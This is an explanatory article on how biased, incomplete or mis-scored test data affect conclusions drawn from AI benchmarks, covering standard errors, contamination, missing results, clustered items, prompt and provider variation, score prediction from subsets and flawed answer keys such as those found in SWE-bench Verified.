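# Robustness of AI evaluation conclusions to biased or incomplete test data

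## What does an evaluation result claim, and how can its data mislead?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, on a limited set of cases. Developers use evaluations to compare and advertise models, researchers use them to track progress, and regulators have begun to use them to decide which rules apply. The conclusions people draw are almost always broader than the cases tested. For example, they may judge a model's general mathematical ability from its answers to a few hundred problems. This inference can fail if the sample of problems is too small or biased. A conclusion is robust to a defect in the data if it would still hold after the defect was fixed.

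AI evaluations usually use benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that a community of researchers shares for comparing models. A metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score, and an item is one question or task in the test.

### Forms of evaluation data

The simplest data come from a fixed set of questions, such as GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school math word problems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) break GSM8K into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (short written answers to the problems) and a metric (an exact match with the answer key). The score is the share of questions the model gets right. Using the same questions for every model makes results comparable across models and years,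 but it also gives the questions time to leak into the training text of later models.

Agent task suites test whether a model can carry out tasks rather than answer questions. A scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent, lets the model take many steps towards a goal, and a checker then examines the outcome. In one suite in the review by Bean and colleagues, agents shop on a mock website, following requests from real people. A run can fail because a tool broke or time ran out, and a model that succeeds at a task on one run may fail at it on another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers language models and agent systems together in its 2026 draft guidance, introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's response to that draft, *NIST benchmark reliability*, draws on more than 500 benchmark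 runs with 14 frontier models. It presents its findings as preliminary, but they agree with field reports that agents do worse in deployment than on benchmarks.

In another kind of evaluation, people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The best-known site for this started as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley, then became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the names appear only after the vote, and votes cast by people who already know the names do not count towards the official rankings. A statistical model then converts the votes into ratings. Arena had counted more than 82 million votes by the end of June 2026. Because visitors write the prompts, the test has no fixed list of items and new ones keep arriving, but they cover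 only what those visitors happen to ask.

### Four kinds of conclusion

People draw four kinds of conclusions from such data. An absolute level describes one model's performance, such as solving 80% of problems of a given sort. A ranking places one model above another. A trend describes how scores change from one generation of models to the next. A threshold judgement places a model on one side of a line, such as "below the danger level". For example, Eriksson and colleagues note that benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models the European Union's AI Act classes as carrying systemic risk.

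The same defect can spoil one of these and spare another. To see why, write the measured score of model $m$ as

$$x_m = a_m + b_m + e_m,$$

where $a_m$ is the accuracy the evaluator wants to know, $b_m$ is an error in one direction and $e_m$ is a chance error. Leave chance aside for a moment. The level is then wrong by $b_m$. A comparison of models A and B is wrong only by $b_A - b_B$, so an error that both models share cancels out. A trend is wrong by however much the error grew or shrank between generations. A threshold judgement is wrong only if the error carries the score across the line.

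Suppose models A and B have true accuracies of 84% and 78%, and a faulty answer key lowers their measured scores to 78% and 72%. Both scores are wrong, but A still leads by six points, so the ranking is correct. The trend is also correct if later models are scored with the same key and lose the same six points. The effect on a threshold judgement depends on the threshold. If models are judged dangerous above 60%, the error changes neither judgement, but if the threshold is 80%, the evaluator declares A safe when it is not.

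Suppose instead that the answer key is right but B's training data contained some of the test items, which raises only B's score, by eight points. B then scores 86% and overtakes A. The ranking is wrong, and so is any trend that includes B's score, but A's measured level is still correct.

Real defects rarely shift every model's score by the same amount, so they usually cancel only partly when models are compared. Ratings based on votes describe only the differences between models, so adding 100 points to every rating would leave every predicted win rate unchanged. An Arena rating can therefore support a ranking, but by itself it cannot show that a model is good enough or safe enough for a given job.

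### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

A score of 80% on 200 items can answer two different questions, and evaluators often fail to say which one they have in mind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report with the number AI 800-3, give the two answers separate names. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance over the wider population of items like those in the test. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gets item $i$ right, then

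$$\text{benchmark accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad \text{generalized accuracy} = \mathbb{E}[p_i],$$

where the average on the left runs over the $n$ items in the test and the expectation on the right runs over the whole population from which they came.

The difference matters most for uncertainty. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, one pass through the 200 items determines its benchmark accuracy exactly. Its generalized accuracy stays uncertain, because another 200 items from the same population would have given a somewhat different score. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, illustrates this with the results of a selection of language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so one model can beat another on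 the test without clear evidence that it is better at questions of this kind.

Generalized accuracy may still not be what people want to know. The target population is all the questions, tasks or uses that a conclusion is meant to cover. If a hospital wants to know how a model handles its patients' questions, those questions are the target population, and medical licensing exam questions belong to a different one. Even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy on exam questions would not establish how the model handles patients' questions.

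### Standard error and bias

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For an average over $n$ items it equals the standard deviation of the item scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$. When items are simply right or wrong and the share correct is $p$, this becomes

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.028,$$

or 2.8 percentage points for a model that gets 80% of 200 items right. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, from 74.5% to 85.5%. As NIST explains, this calculation is valid for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy it makes the interval too wide, because it allows for a choice of items that the narrower question treats as fixed.

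Bias is an error in one direction that more data of the same kind does not remove. Suppose a model's true generalized accuracy is 75%, but contamination (exposure to the test items or their answers before the test) raises its measured accuracy to 80%. With 200 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74.5% to 85.5%, which barely includes the true value. With 3,200 items contaminated to the same degree, the standard error falls to 0.7 points and the interval narrows to between 78.6% and 81.4%, which excludes the true value by a wide margin. The typical total error, $\sqrt{SE^2 + \text{bias}^2}$, falls only from 5.7 points to 5.05, and adding more such items cannot bring it below 5.

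Whether an error counts as chance or as bias depends on what the evaluator would vary in a repeat. AI judges, language models that score another model's outputs, make this concrete. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) splits the error in benchmarks with AI judges into components, among them the luck of which items suit which system and the tendency of a particular judge to favour a particular system. In a comparison of systems the error variance has the form

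$$\sigma^2_{\delta} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system, item}}}{n_{\text{items}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system, judge}}}{n_{\text{judges}}} + \dots,$$

where the remaining terms shrink as either number grows. More items reduce the first term and do nothing to the second. With a single judge that second term keeps its full size whether the test has 200 items or 200,000, so for anyone who sticks to one judge it behaves as a bias. Add judges with different leanings and the same error begins to average out.

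### Five defects in the data

The defects that can mislead an evaluator fall into five groups, which differ in the error they cause and the conclusions they put at risk.

| Defect | What goes wrong | Error it causes | Do more data of the same kind help? | Conclusions most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few items | Chance decides which items the test contains | Large standard error | Yes | Rankings of close models; thresholds near the score |
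| Wrong scoring | An answer key, a task checker or an AI judge marks right outputs wrong, or wrong ones right | Bias, either way | No | Levels and thresholds; rankings too if the scoring favours some models |
| Contamination | The model met the items or their answers before the test | Bias, usually upwards | No | Levels; rankings and trends if exposure differs between models |
| Unrepresentative items | The items differ from the target population | Bias, either way | No | Levels and thresholds in real use; rankings if models have different strengths |
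| Missing results | Some items, runs or models have no score | Larger standard error, and bias if the gaps follow a pattern | Only against the standard error | Any, depending on where the gaps lie |

Several of these problems can affect one score at once, and they may partly cancel out. For example, contamination can raise a result by about as much as a faulty answer key lowers it. A fix usually addresses only one problem. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST announced a program in July 2026 that tests models on datasets hidden from their developers to limit contamination. Hiding the datasets does not correct a wrong answer key, and it may make the errors harder to find because fewer people can check the items.

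### Three kinds of missing results

The harm missing results do to an evaluation depends on why they are missing. Following work by Donald Rubin in the 1970s, statisticians distinguish three cases. Results are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap is unrelated to any result, seen or unseen. They are missing at random if that chance depends only on things the evaluator has recorded, such as the model or the type of item. They are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing values themselves, even after accounting for everything recorded.

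Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, treated missing benchmark results as completely random. Of 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of benchmark results for freely available models, 181 lacked complete results. Kearns found no relationship between the gaps and a model's size, publication date or overall performance, and dropped the 181 models. Dropping 4% of the data this way is reasonable, though Kearns could only check for relationships with information the leaderboard had recorded.

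*SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, offers a plausible case of results missing at random. Only 1.15% of its outputs are missing, but all 232 of them belong to three of the eighteen models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna lacks 77 of its 270 workplace-chat outputs, or 29%, including every output for six of the 27 chat scenarios. If the missing outputs would have been no better or worse than Luna's other outputs in comparable scenarios, the gaps depend only on the model and the scenario, which are both recorded. A plain average could still make Luna's chat score too good if the six scenarios were unusually hard, but other models' scores on those scenarios would reveal the difficulty and allow a correction. *SlopBench* also rescored all the models using only scenarios with no gaps. Both ends of the ranking stayed the same, so the claim about which models are best and worst is robust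 to these gaps. The exact order in the middle is not robust, since seven models moved there, though each stayed inside the range of ranks already published for it.

Arena's treatment of unreleased models shows how results can go missing not at random. Companies test models on Arena under codenames before release, often in several variants, to find the best one. In April 2025, Arena counted more than 300 of these pre-release tests, compared with about 400 public models. According to Arena, a score reaches the public leaderboard only if the model meets both the company's own criteria for release and Arena's policy. A company has little reason to release a variant that voters disliked, so the missing scores are probably lower than the published ones, but the leaderboard doesn't show by how much.

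Unfinished runs raise the same problem within a single test. Suppose an agent faces 200 tasks, 20 runs time out, and it completes 144 of the other 180. Dropping the timeouts gives a success rate of 80%. If the agent ran out of time because it was stuck, the 20 timeouts are failures and the right figure is 72%. If a server crashed, 80% is a fair estimate. The recorded scores are identical in both cases, so evaluators can't choose between the two figures without knowing why the runs timed out.

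Reused leaderboard data often has large gaps of unclear origin. *BayesAME* (2026), which proposes a Bayesian method of model evaluation, started with 300 models spread evenly over five bands of accuracy, then removed records with incomplete entries, format discrepancies or timeouts. This left 288 models on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, but only 102 on GPQA. If weaker models produce more format errors and timeouts, the 102 no longer represent the five bands evenly.

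Statistical methods that ignore missing results make an assumption about why they are missing. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) fit an item response model, which explains results by each model's ability and each item's difficulty, to the observed results alone. Their method performed well in simulations with different patterns and rates of missing data. In general, though, fitting only the observed results is safe when the other results are missing completely at random or at random, and can go badly wrong when they are missing not at random. It is easy to assume too much about refusals. If an evaluator records safety refusals as blanks, the blanks will be concentrated on items with dangerous content, which are the items a safety evaluation is about.

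### How common weak practice is

Bean and colleagues conducted the broadest review of how benchmark builders handle these matters. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, screened out articles that did not fit the criteria, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers then answered a fixed list of questions about how each benchmark's builders chose items, scored them and supported their claims.

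The percentages that follow are approximate. Most articles had one main reviewer, and when two people independently coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was moderate (0.524 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review describes practice up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the other 84%, readers have to work out for themselves whether a two-point lead could be due to chance, and they can do so only if the article gives enough detail. A ranking can still be correct without a test, and a gap of 30 points on a thousand items hardly needs one.

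Sampling is the more serious weakness, because no later calculation on the same data can repair it. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random or stratified sampling for at least some of their items; stratified sampling divides the population into groups and draws from each. Convenience sampling, which takes whatever datasets are at hand, supplied all the items in 12.3% of benchmarks and some of the items in a further 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. AIME problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score on them would not predict its performance with larger numbers, which language models struggle with. The formula for the standard error assumes that the items are drawn at random from the population being measured. Applied to AIME questions, it gives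 a precise-looking margin for problems with convenient numbers, but that margin leaves out the error from treating the score as a measure of mathematics in general.

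## How much can a small set of test questions show?

The chance error in a score depends on the number of items, how closely the items resemble each other, and choices that evaluators often make only once, such as the wording of the prompt.

### New items and repeated runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the chance error into two parts. One comes from the choice of items. The other comes from the luck of each run, since a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Let $x_i$ be the model's average score on item $i$ over endless runs, and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of a single run around that average. If the model answers each of $n$ items $K$ times, the variance of its mean score is

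$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right).$$

More items shrink both terms, while more runs shrink only the second.

In Miller's example, the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, so $\text{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and the average run variance is 1/6. On a test with 198 items, the size of GPQA-Diamond, one run per item gives a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. A second run of every item lowers it to 2.9 points, while adding 198 new items instead lowers it to 2.5. No number of repeat runs would bring it below 2.1 points, the standard error from a single run on each of 594 items.

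Running the same items again is often worthwhile anyway, because good items are expensive. CUAD, a set of 510 labelled legal contracts, cost an estimated $2 million to make. The usual mistake is to count repeats as new items. Treating two runs of 198 items as 396 independent answers, for example, gives a standard error of 2.5 points when the right figure is 2.9.

If the question is only about benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed, so the first term disappears and repeated runs can make the remaining error as small as the evaluator likes. Repeated runs also show whether an agent fails consistently, which a mean score hides. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends several runs per task (its own study used five) because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One may always fail the same tasks, which a developer can then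 fix or avoid, while the other fails unpredictably.

NIST found a similar contrast between two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on both. On word problems about small tables, results were fairly consistent across runs of the same question but varied more between questions. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, more of the variation was between runs of the same question. Adding runs therefore helps more on the logic task, and adding questions helps more on the table task.

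Some evaluators try to remove the luck by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its outputs are, but Miller advises against it. Suppose the chances of success on a true/false test are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so every $x_i$ becomes 0 or 1, and $\text{Var}(x)$ triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as for one run at the original temperature, but repeated runs can no longer reduce it. If the chances of success instead run from 1/3 to 1, temperature zero also raises the expected score from 67% to 75%, which is a bias if users will run the model at the original temperature.

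### Is an 84% model better than an 80% model?

Suppose model A gets 80% of the 198 items right and model B gets 84%. Their standard errors are 2.8 and 2.6 points. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{2.84^2 + 2.61^2} \approx 3.9 \text{ points},$$

so the 95% confidence interval for B's lead is 4 points, give or take 7.6.

The scores are not really independent, because both models answered the same items and tend to find the same ones hard. A lucky draw of easy items raises both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which uses the difference between the two models on each item:

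$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\text{Corr}(s_A, s_B)}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 2.7 points. B's lead is then 4 points, give or take 5.4, so the interval still includes zero.

The item counts show why. A correlation of about 0.5 means that both models get roughly 148 items right, both miss another 20, B alone gets 19 right, and A alone gets 11 right. The comparison therefore depends on the 30 items where they differ. If a coin flip decided each of those 30, the split would be at least as uneven as 19 to 11 about one time in five.

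If the true gap is 4 points and the correlation stays at 0.5, a test needs about 725 items for an 80% chance of detecting it. Miller recommends doing this calculation, called a power analysis, before running a test. Pairing requires no extra testing, but it does require each model's result on each item, so readers who have only two published totals must use the wider interval. Repeated runs also make pairing more effective because they reduce the random variation in each model's scores, which is independent between A and B and so weakens the correlation.

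### Items that come in groups

These formulas treat each item as a separate draw. Many tests instead ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may then miss all of its questions. Clustered standard errors allow for this. The ordinary standard error squares each item's deviation from the mean score separately. The clustered one first adds up the deviations within each group $g$ to a total $D_g$, and then squares the totals:

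$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g D_g^2}.$$

The two standard errors are about equal when results within a group are unrelated, but each group counts as a single item when its results are identical.

Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests, with and without adjusting for groups of related questions. On RACE-H, a reading test, the adjustment raised the standard error by 10%. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, it nearly doubled the standard error. On DROP, another reading test, it tripled the standard error, so DROP's 9,622 questions about 588 passages gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions.

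The bootstrap is another way to estimate chance error. The evaluator draws items at random from the test, where the same item can be drawn more than once, and recalculates the score. After thousands of such draws, the spread of the recalculated scores estimates the chance error. If the items are grouped, the evaluator draws whole groups. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, since the formulas above give the answer directly, but useful for complicated sampling schemes.

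Both methods work poorly when there are few groups. Qiu (2026) tested this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* using GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of a math problem from one template by changing details such as the numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, scored a small math model on them, and checked how often 95% intervals contained the model's score on the full pool.

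| How the 100 problems were drawn | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Ordinary intervals containing the full score | Intervals from a bootstrap of whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

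Survey statisticians call the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance the design effect. It equals $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74 for these templates, so with ten variants each the design effect is about 7.7, and 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones.

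Grouping matters less on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from 12 software projects, because a typical agent's results on tasks from the same project are only weakly correlated. Still, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole set. Large projects contribute most of the 500 tasks, so choosing projects with equal probability also lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points, a bias that clustered standard errors don't measure.

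With 40 tasks from a single project, the bootstrap intervals never contained the full score, because there was only one group to redraw. Qiu addresses this by estimating $\rho$ from other systems' public results. Ten earlier submissions were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new submission to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects. Individual systems differed more, so an evaluator should recalculate $\rho$ once the new results are available.

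### Intervals for very small tests

An interval of two standard errors on each side of the average relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many current tests are too small for the theorem to be reliable. For instance, MLE-bench has 75 machine learning competitions, and larger benchmarks often report separate results for small groups of items.

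The formula fails most clearly on a perfect score. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because every redrawn set also contains only right answers. The Wilson interval, another formula for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely is almost the same, from 83.9% to 99.9%. It is the middle 95% of a $\text{Beta}(1+S,\,1+n-S)$ distribution, where $S$ is the number of right answers out of $n$.

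Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known true accuracies and counted how often each interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also fell below 95%, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% even on smaller tests. When items came in groups, only a Bayesian model of the groups worked at every size tested. The main simulations favoured the Bayesian methods somewhat, because they drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that those methods start from. But in simulations that drew them from a different distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the usual ones.

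The usual interval and the Wilson interval are nearly the same for the 198-item test. For a score of 80%, the usual interval runs from 74.4% to 85.6% and the Wilson interval from 73.9% to 85.0%. The choice between them matters for tests with a few dozen items and for scores near 0% or 100%.

### Models of ability and difficulty

A plain average treats all right answers alike. An item response model separates the model's ability $\theta_m$ from the item's difficulty $b_i$. In its simplest form, the probability $p_{mi}$ that model $m$ gets item $i$ right satisfies

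$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m - b_i.$$

A model with an 80% chance on an item of average difficulty has about a 60% chance on an item one unit harder and a 92% chance on an item one unit easier. Some versions multiply the right-hand side by $a_i$, which measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones.

In that version, the information an item provides about ability is proportional to $a_i^2\,p(1-p)$. An item the model solves 95% of the time therefore provides less than a fifth as much information as one with the same $a_i$ that it solves half the time. Information from different items can be added together only if ability is the only reason their results are related. The LessWrong post *Enough is enough* corrects for other links between items by multiplying the total by a deflation factor.

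The report by Keller and colleagues uses a related family, generalized linear mixed models. A simple mixed model keeps the equation above but treats the difficulties as random draws from a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$, which it estimates from the data. Averaging over that distribution gives the generalized accuracy:

$$\text{generalized accuracy}_m = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim N(0,\tau^2)}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m - b)}}\right].$$

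This method requires more assumptions than a plain average. The simple version assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve and that the same questions are hard for every model. A model that is strong in chemistry and weak in physics violates the second assumption unless the evaluator adds a term for subject.

Keller and colleagues compared the approaches on simulated data and on the results of 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual knowledge test. On GPQA-Diamond, all methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy. The intervals were widest for the plain average, narrower for the average over repeated runs, and narrowest for the mixed model. Nobody knows the 22 models' true generalized accuracies, so only the simulations can show whether the narrower intervals are right, and only for the kinds of data simulated.

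GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were estimated to be especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty for models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. An evaluator who used the labels to make an easy and a hard version of the test could end up with two versions of similar difficulty.

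### Prompts, scaffolds and providers

Evaluators usually test a model with one prompt format, in one scaffold, through one provider (a company that hosts the model and supplies access to it). If a conclusion is meant to hold for other reasonable choices, each of these is a sample of one. With $P$ prompts and $S$ scaffolds, the variance becomes roughly

$$\frac{\text{Var}(x)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{nK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{scaffold}}}{S}.$$

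Suppose that changing the prompt typically moves a score by 3 points. If a test uses only one prompt, this variation raises the standard error for an 80% score on 198 items from 2.8 to 4.1 points. With 20,000 items, the standard error would still be 3 points.

The research organization Epoch AI measured several of these effects, as The Decoder reported in *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. On GPQA-Diamond, the same model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration. Popular testing libraries use different prompts and temperatures, so two careful evaluators could publish results six points apart, which is more than the gap between models A and B. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by up to 15. This effect is a source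 of error when people use the results to rank the underlying models, but not when someone is buying an agent with a fixed scaffold, because the scaffold is part of the product.

The choice of provider caused the widest swings in scores. GLM-4.6, an open-weight model (anyone can download and host it), scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond through some of the 15 providers tested and below 40% through others. Epoch AI traced such problems to rate limits, empty or cut-off answers and incorrectly transmitted settings. These faults mostly lower scores, so averaging over more providers would not remove this bias. It is better to find the broken connections and rerun those tests.

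In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied prompts more systematically by altering the questions in eight benchmarks without changing the right answers. They paraphrased questions or added typos, extra spaces, quotation marks or personas. An AI judge and human annotators found that 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the information needed to answer them. The effect on scores depended heavily on the kind of change. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst change to words or spacing lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning. The worst paraphrase lowered them by 0.4 points for Opus, 5.7 for GPT-5, and at most 1.2 for each of the six open-weight models.

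The paraphrase results are probably the better guide to the error from choosing one sensible prompt, since evaluators don't normally put typos in their questions. They may underestimate that error somewhat, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that it may have made the questions easier by standardizing the language.

A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, but even one swap between two nearly equal models counted as a change. When the prompt contained no worked examples, rank correlations, which equal 1 when the order is unchanged, were between 0.87 and 0.91 for split words and extra spaces around punctuation. They were only between 0.63 and 0.67 for added quotation marks and line breaks, which reordered the models substantially.

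Romanou and colleagues also estimate that prompt changes account for about half of the variance in right and wrong answers for most of the open-weight models, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits, because the models answered each version of a question only once, and some answers would have changed even with the same prompt. The figures also apply to single answers, not to mean scores. If a new prompt turns some right answers wrong and a similar number of wrong answers right, the mean barely moves.

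### Predicting a full score from a few items

Running a model on every item can be expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate a full score from a small subset. They start with source models, which have already been run on the whole test, and learn how results on the subset relate to the full score. They then run a new model on the subset alone and predict its full score.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods of predicting a model's full benchmark score from a few items. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models, and new models answered at most 50 items in the main experiments. Prediction worked well when the new models were chosen at random from all the models. The plain average of 50 random items missed the full score by 4.8 points on average. A regression on 50 random items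 missed by 2.9, and the best method, which searched 10,000 random subsets for a good one, missed by 2.7. Most of the improvement came from the regression, and little came from choosing items carefully.

Zhang and colleagues then used the weakest half of the models as source models and predicted the scores of the top 30%. This is closer to how developers would use such a method, since they usually want to test a model that is better than its predecessors. The plain average was off by 4.6 points, about the same as before, but the regression was off by 13.6. Going from 50 to 200 items cut the plain average's error to 2.0 points but the regression's only to 11.1. Because the regression's error persisted with more items, it was mostly bias. The regression was fitted to the relationship between weak models' results on the subset and their full scores, which did not hold for strong models.

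One method did better than the plain average in both settings. Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) uses the source models to predict the new model's result on every item, then uses the predictions only to correct the average of a random sample. With $n$ sampled items out of $N$, the estimate is

$$\bar{s}_{\text{sample}} + \frac{N-n}{N}\left(\bar{\hat{s}}_{\text{rest}} - \bar{\hat{s}}_{\text{sample}}\right),$$

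where $\hat{s}$ stands for predicted results. Suppose a model gets 70% on 50 items out of 1,000, and the predictions average 68% for those 50 and 72% for the rest. The sample was apparently a little hard, so the estimate rises to 73.8%. If the predictions are poor in the same way for sampled and unsampled items, the errors cancel in the subtraction.

For the stronger models, AIPW had an error of 4.0 points with 50 items, compared with 4.6 for the plain average. Using 100 random items reduced the error to 3.1. When the new models resembled the old ones, the best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 items, compared with 3.3 for 100 random items. These averages do not support Zhang and colleagues' claim that a random sample of twice the size beats every method even in this setting.

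*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) confirms the main result with other methods. When the source models came from the weaker part of the range and the new models from the top 30%, a random sample beat every method except AIPW on all four measures of accuracy. AIPW did significantly worse than the other prediction methods when the source and new models were alike. *BayesAME* adds a Bayesian version of AIPW that matched or beat the original on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU. Prediction can save a lot of computing when a developer is comparing many variants of a familiar model. A random sample is safer for a new model that may be much stronger than the source models, and AIPW offers a modest improvement if the source models' item-level results are available.

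## What do wrong answer keys and broken tasks do to scores?

Let $u$ be the share of a model's right answers that a faulty answer key or task checker rejects, and $v$ the share of its wrong answers that the key or checker accepts. A model with true accuracy $a$ then has a measured score of

$$x = (1-u)\,a + v\,(1-a).$$

If $u$ and $v$ are the same for two models, the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by $1-u-v$.

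### A lower ceiling and a smaller gap

If 30% of a test's items reject every correct answer and the rest work properly, a perfect model would score 70%. A model with a true accuracy of 95% would score 66.5%, and one with 98% would score 68.6%. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.1. The better model's true error rate is less than half the other's (2% against 5%), yet their measured failure rates are almost the same (31.4% against 33.5%).

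Broken items also make the gap between two models harder to detect. If 150 items on a 500-item test are broken, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores rises from 1.2 to 3.0 points. A paired comparison avoids most of this loss of precision. Both models fail the broken items, so those items add nothing to the difference, and the test works like one with only the 350 sound items.

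### Errors that favour one model

The ranking of two models can reverse if the scoring rejects more right answers from one than from the other. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, found an error of this kind in GSM8K results from HELM, a public leaderboard. On a question about a price, the automatic grader accepted "7" but rejected "7.00". Suppose 60 of 1,000 problems ask for an amount of money, and the grader makes this error on all of them. Model A has a true accuracy of 96% and always writes the cents, while model B has a true accuracy of 93% and never does. A loses about 58 right answers and its score drops to 90.2%, below B's 93%.

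About 5% of the questions in GSM8K are invalid. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, moved from third-to-last place to second after other researchers revised the benchmark. Strong models answer nearly all of the valid questions correctly, so invalid questions can cause most of their recorded mistakes, and a handful of those mistakes can change the ranking.

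Sometimes an error affects one group of items. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), twelve models, including three that scored above 67% overall, all scored 0% in Bengali on one round of questions. A defective item caused this, and some models had reasoned at length to the answer that the corrupted text supported. Anyone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models were bad at Bengali.

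### Coding tasks that reject correct solutions

In SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives a description of a problem in a real software project and writes a patch, a change to the code. Hidden tests then check whether the patch works. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 to remove bad tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original, and OpenAI kept 500.

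Many bad tasks remained in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 tasks that its reasoning model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. For example, one task required a function named exactly `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

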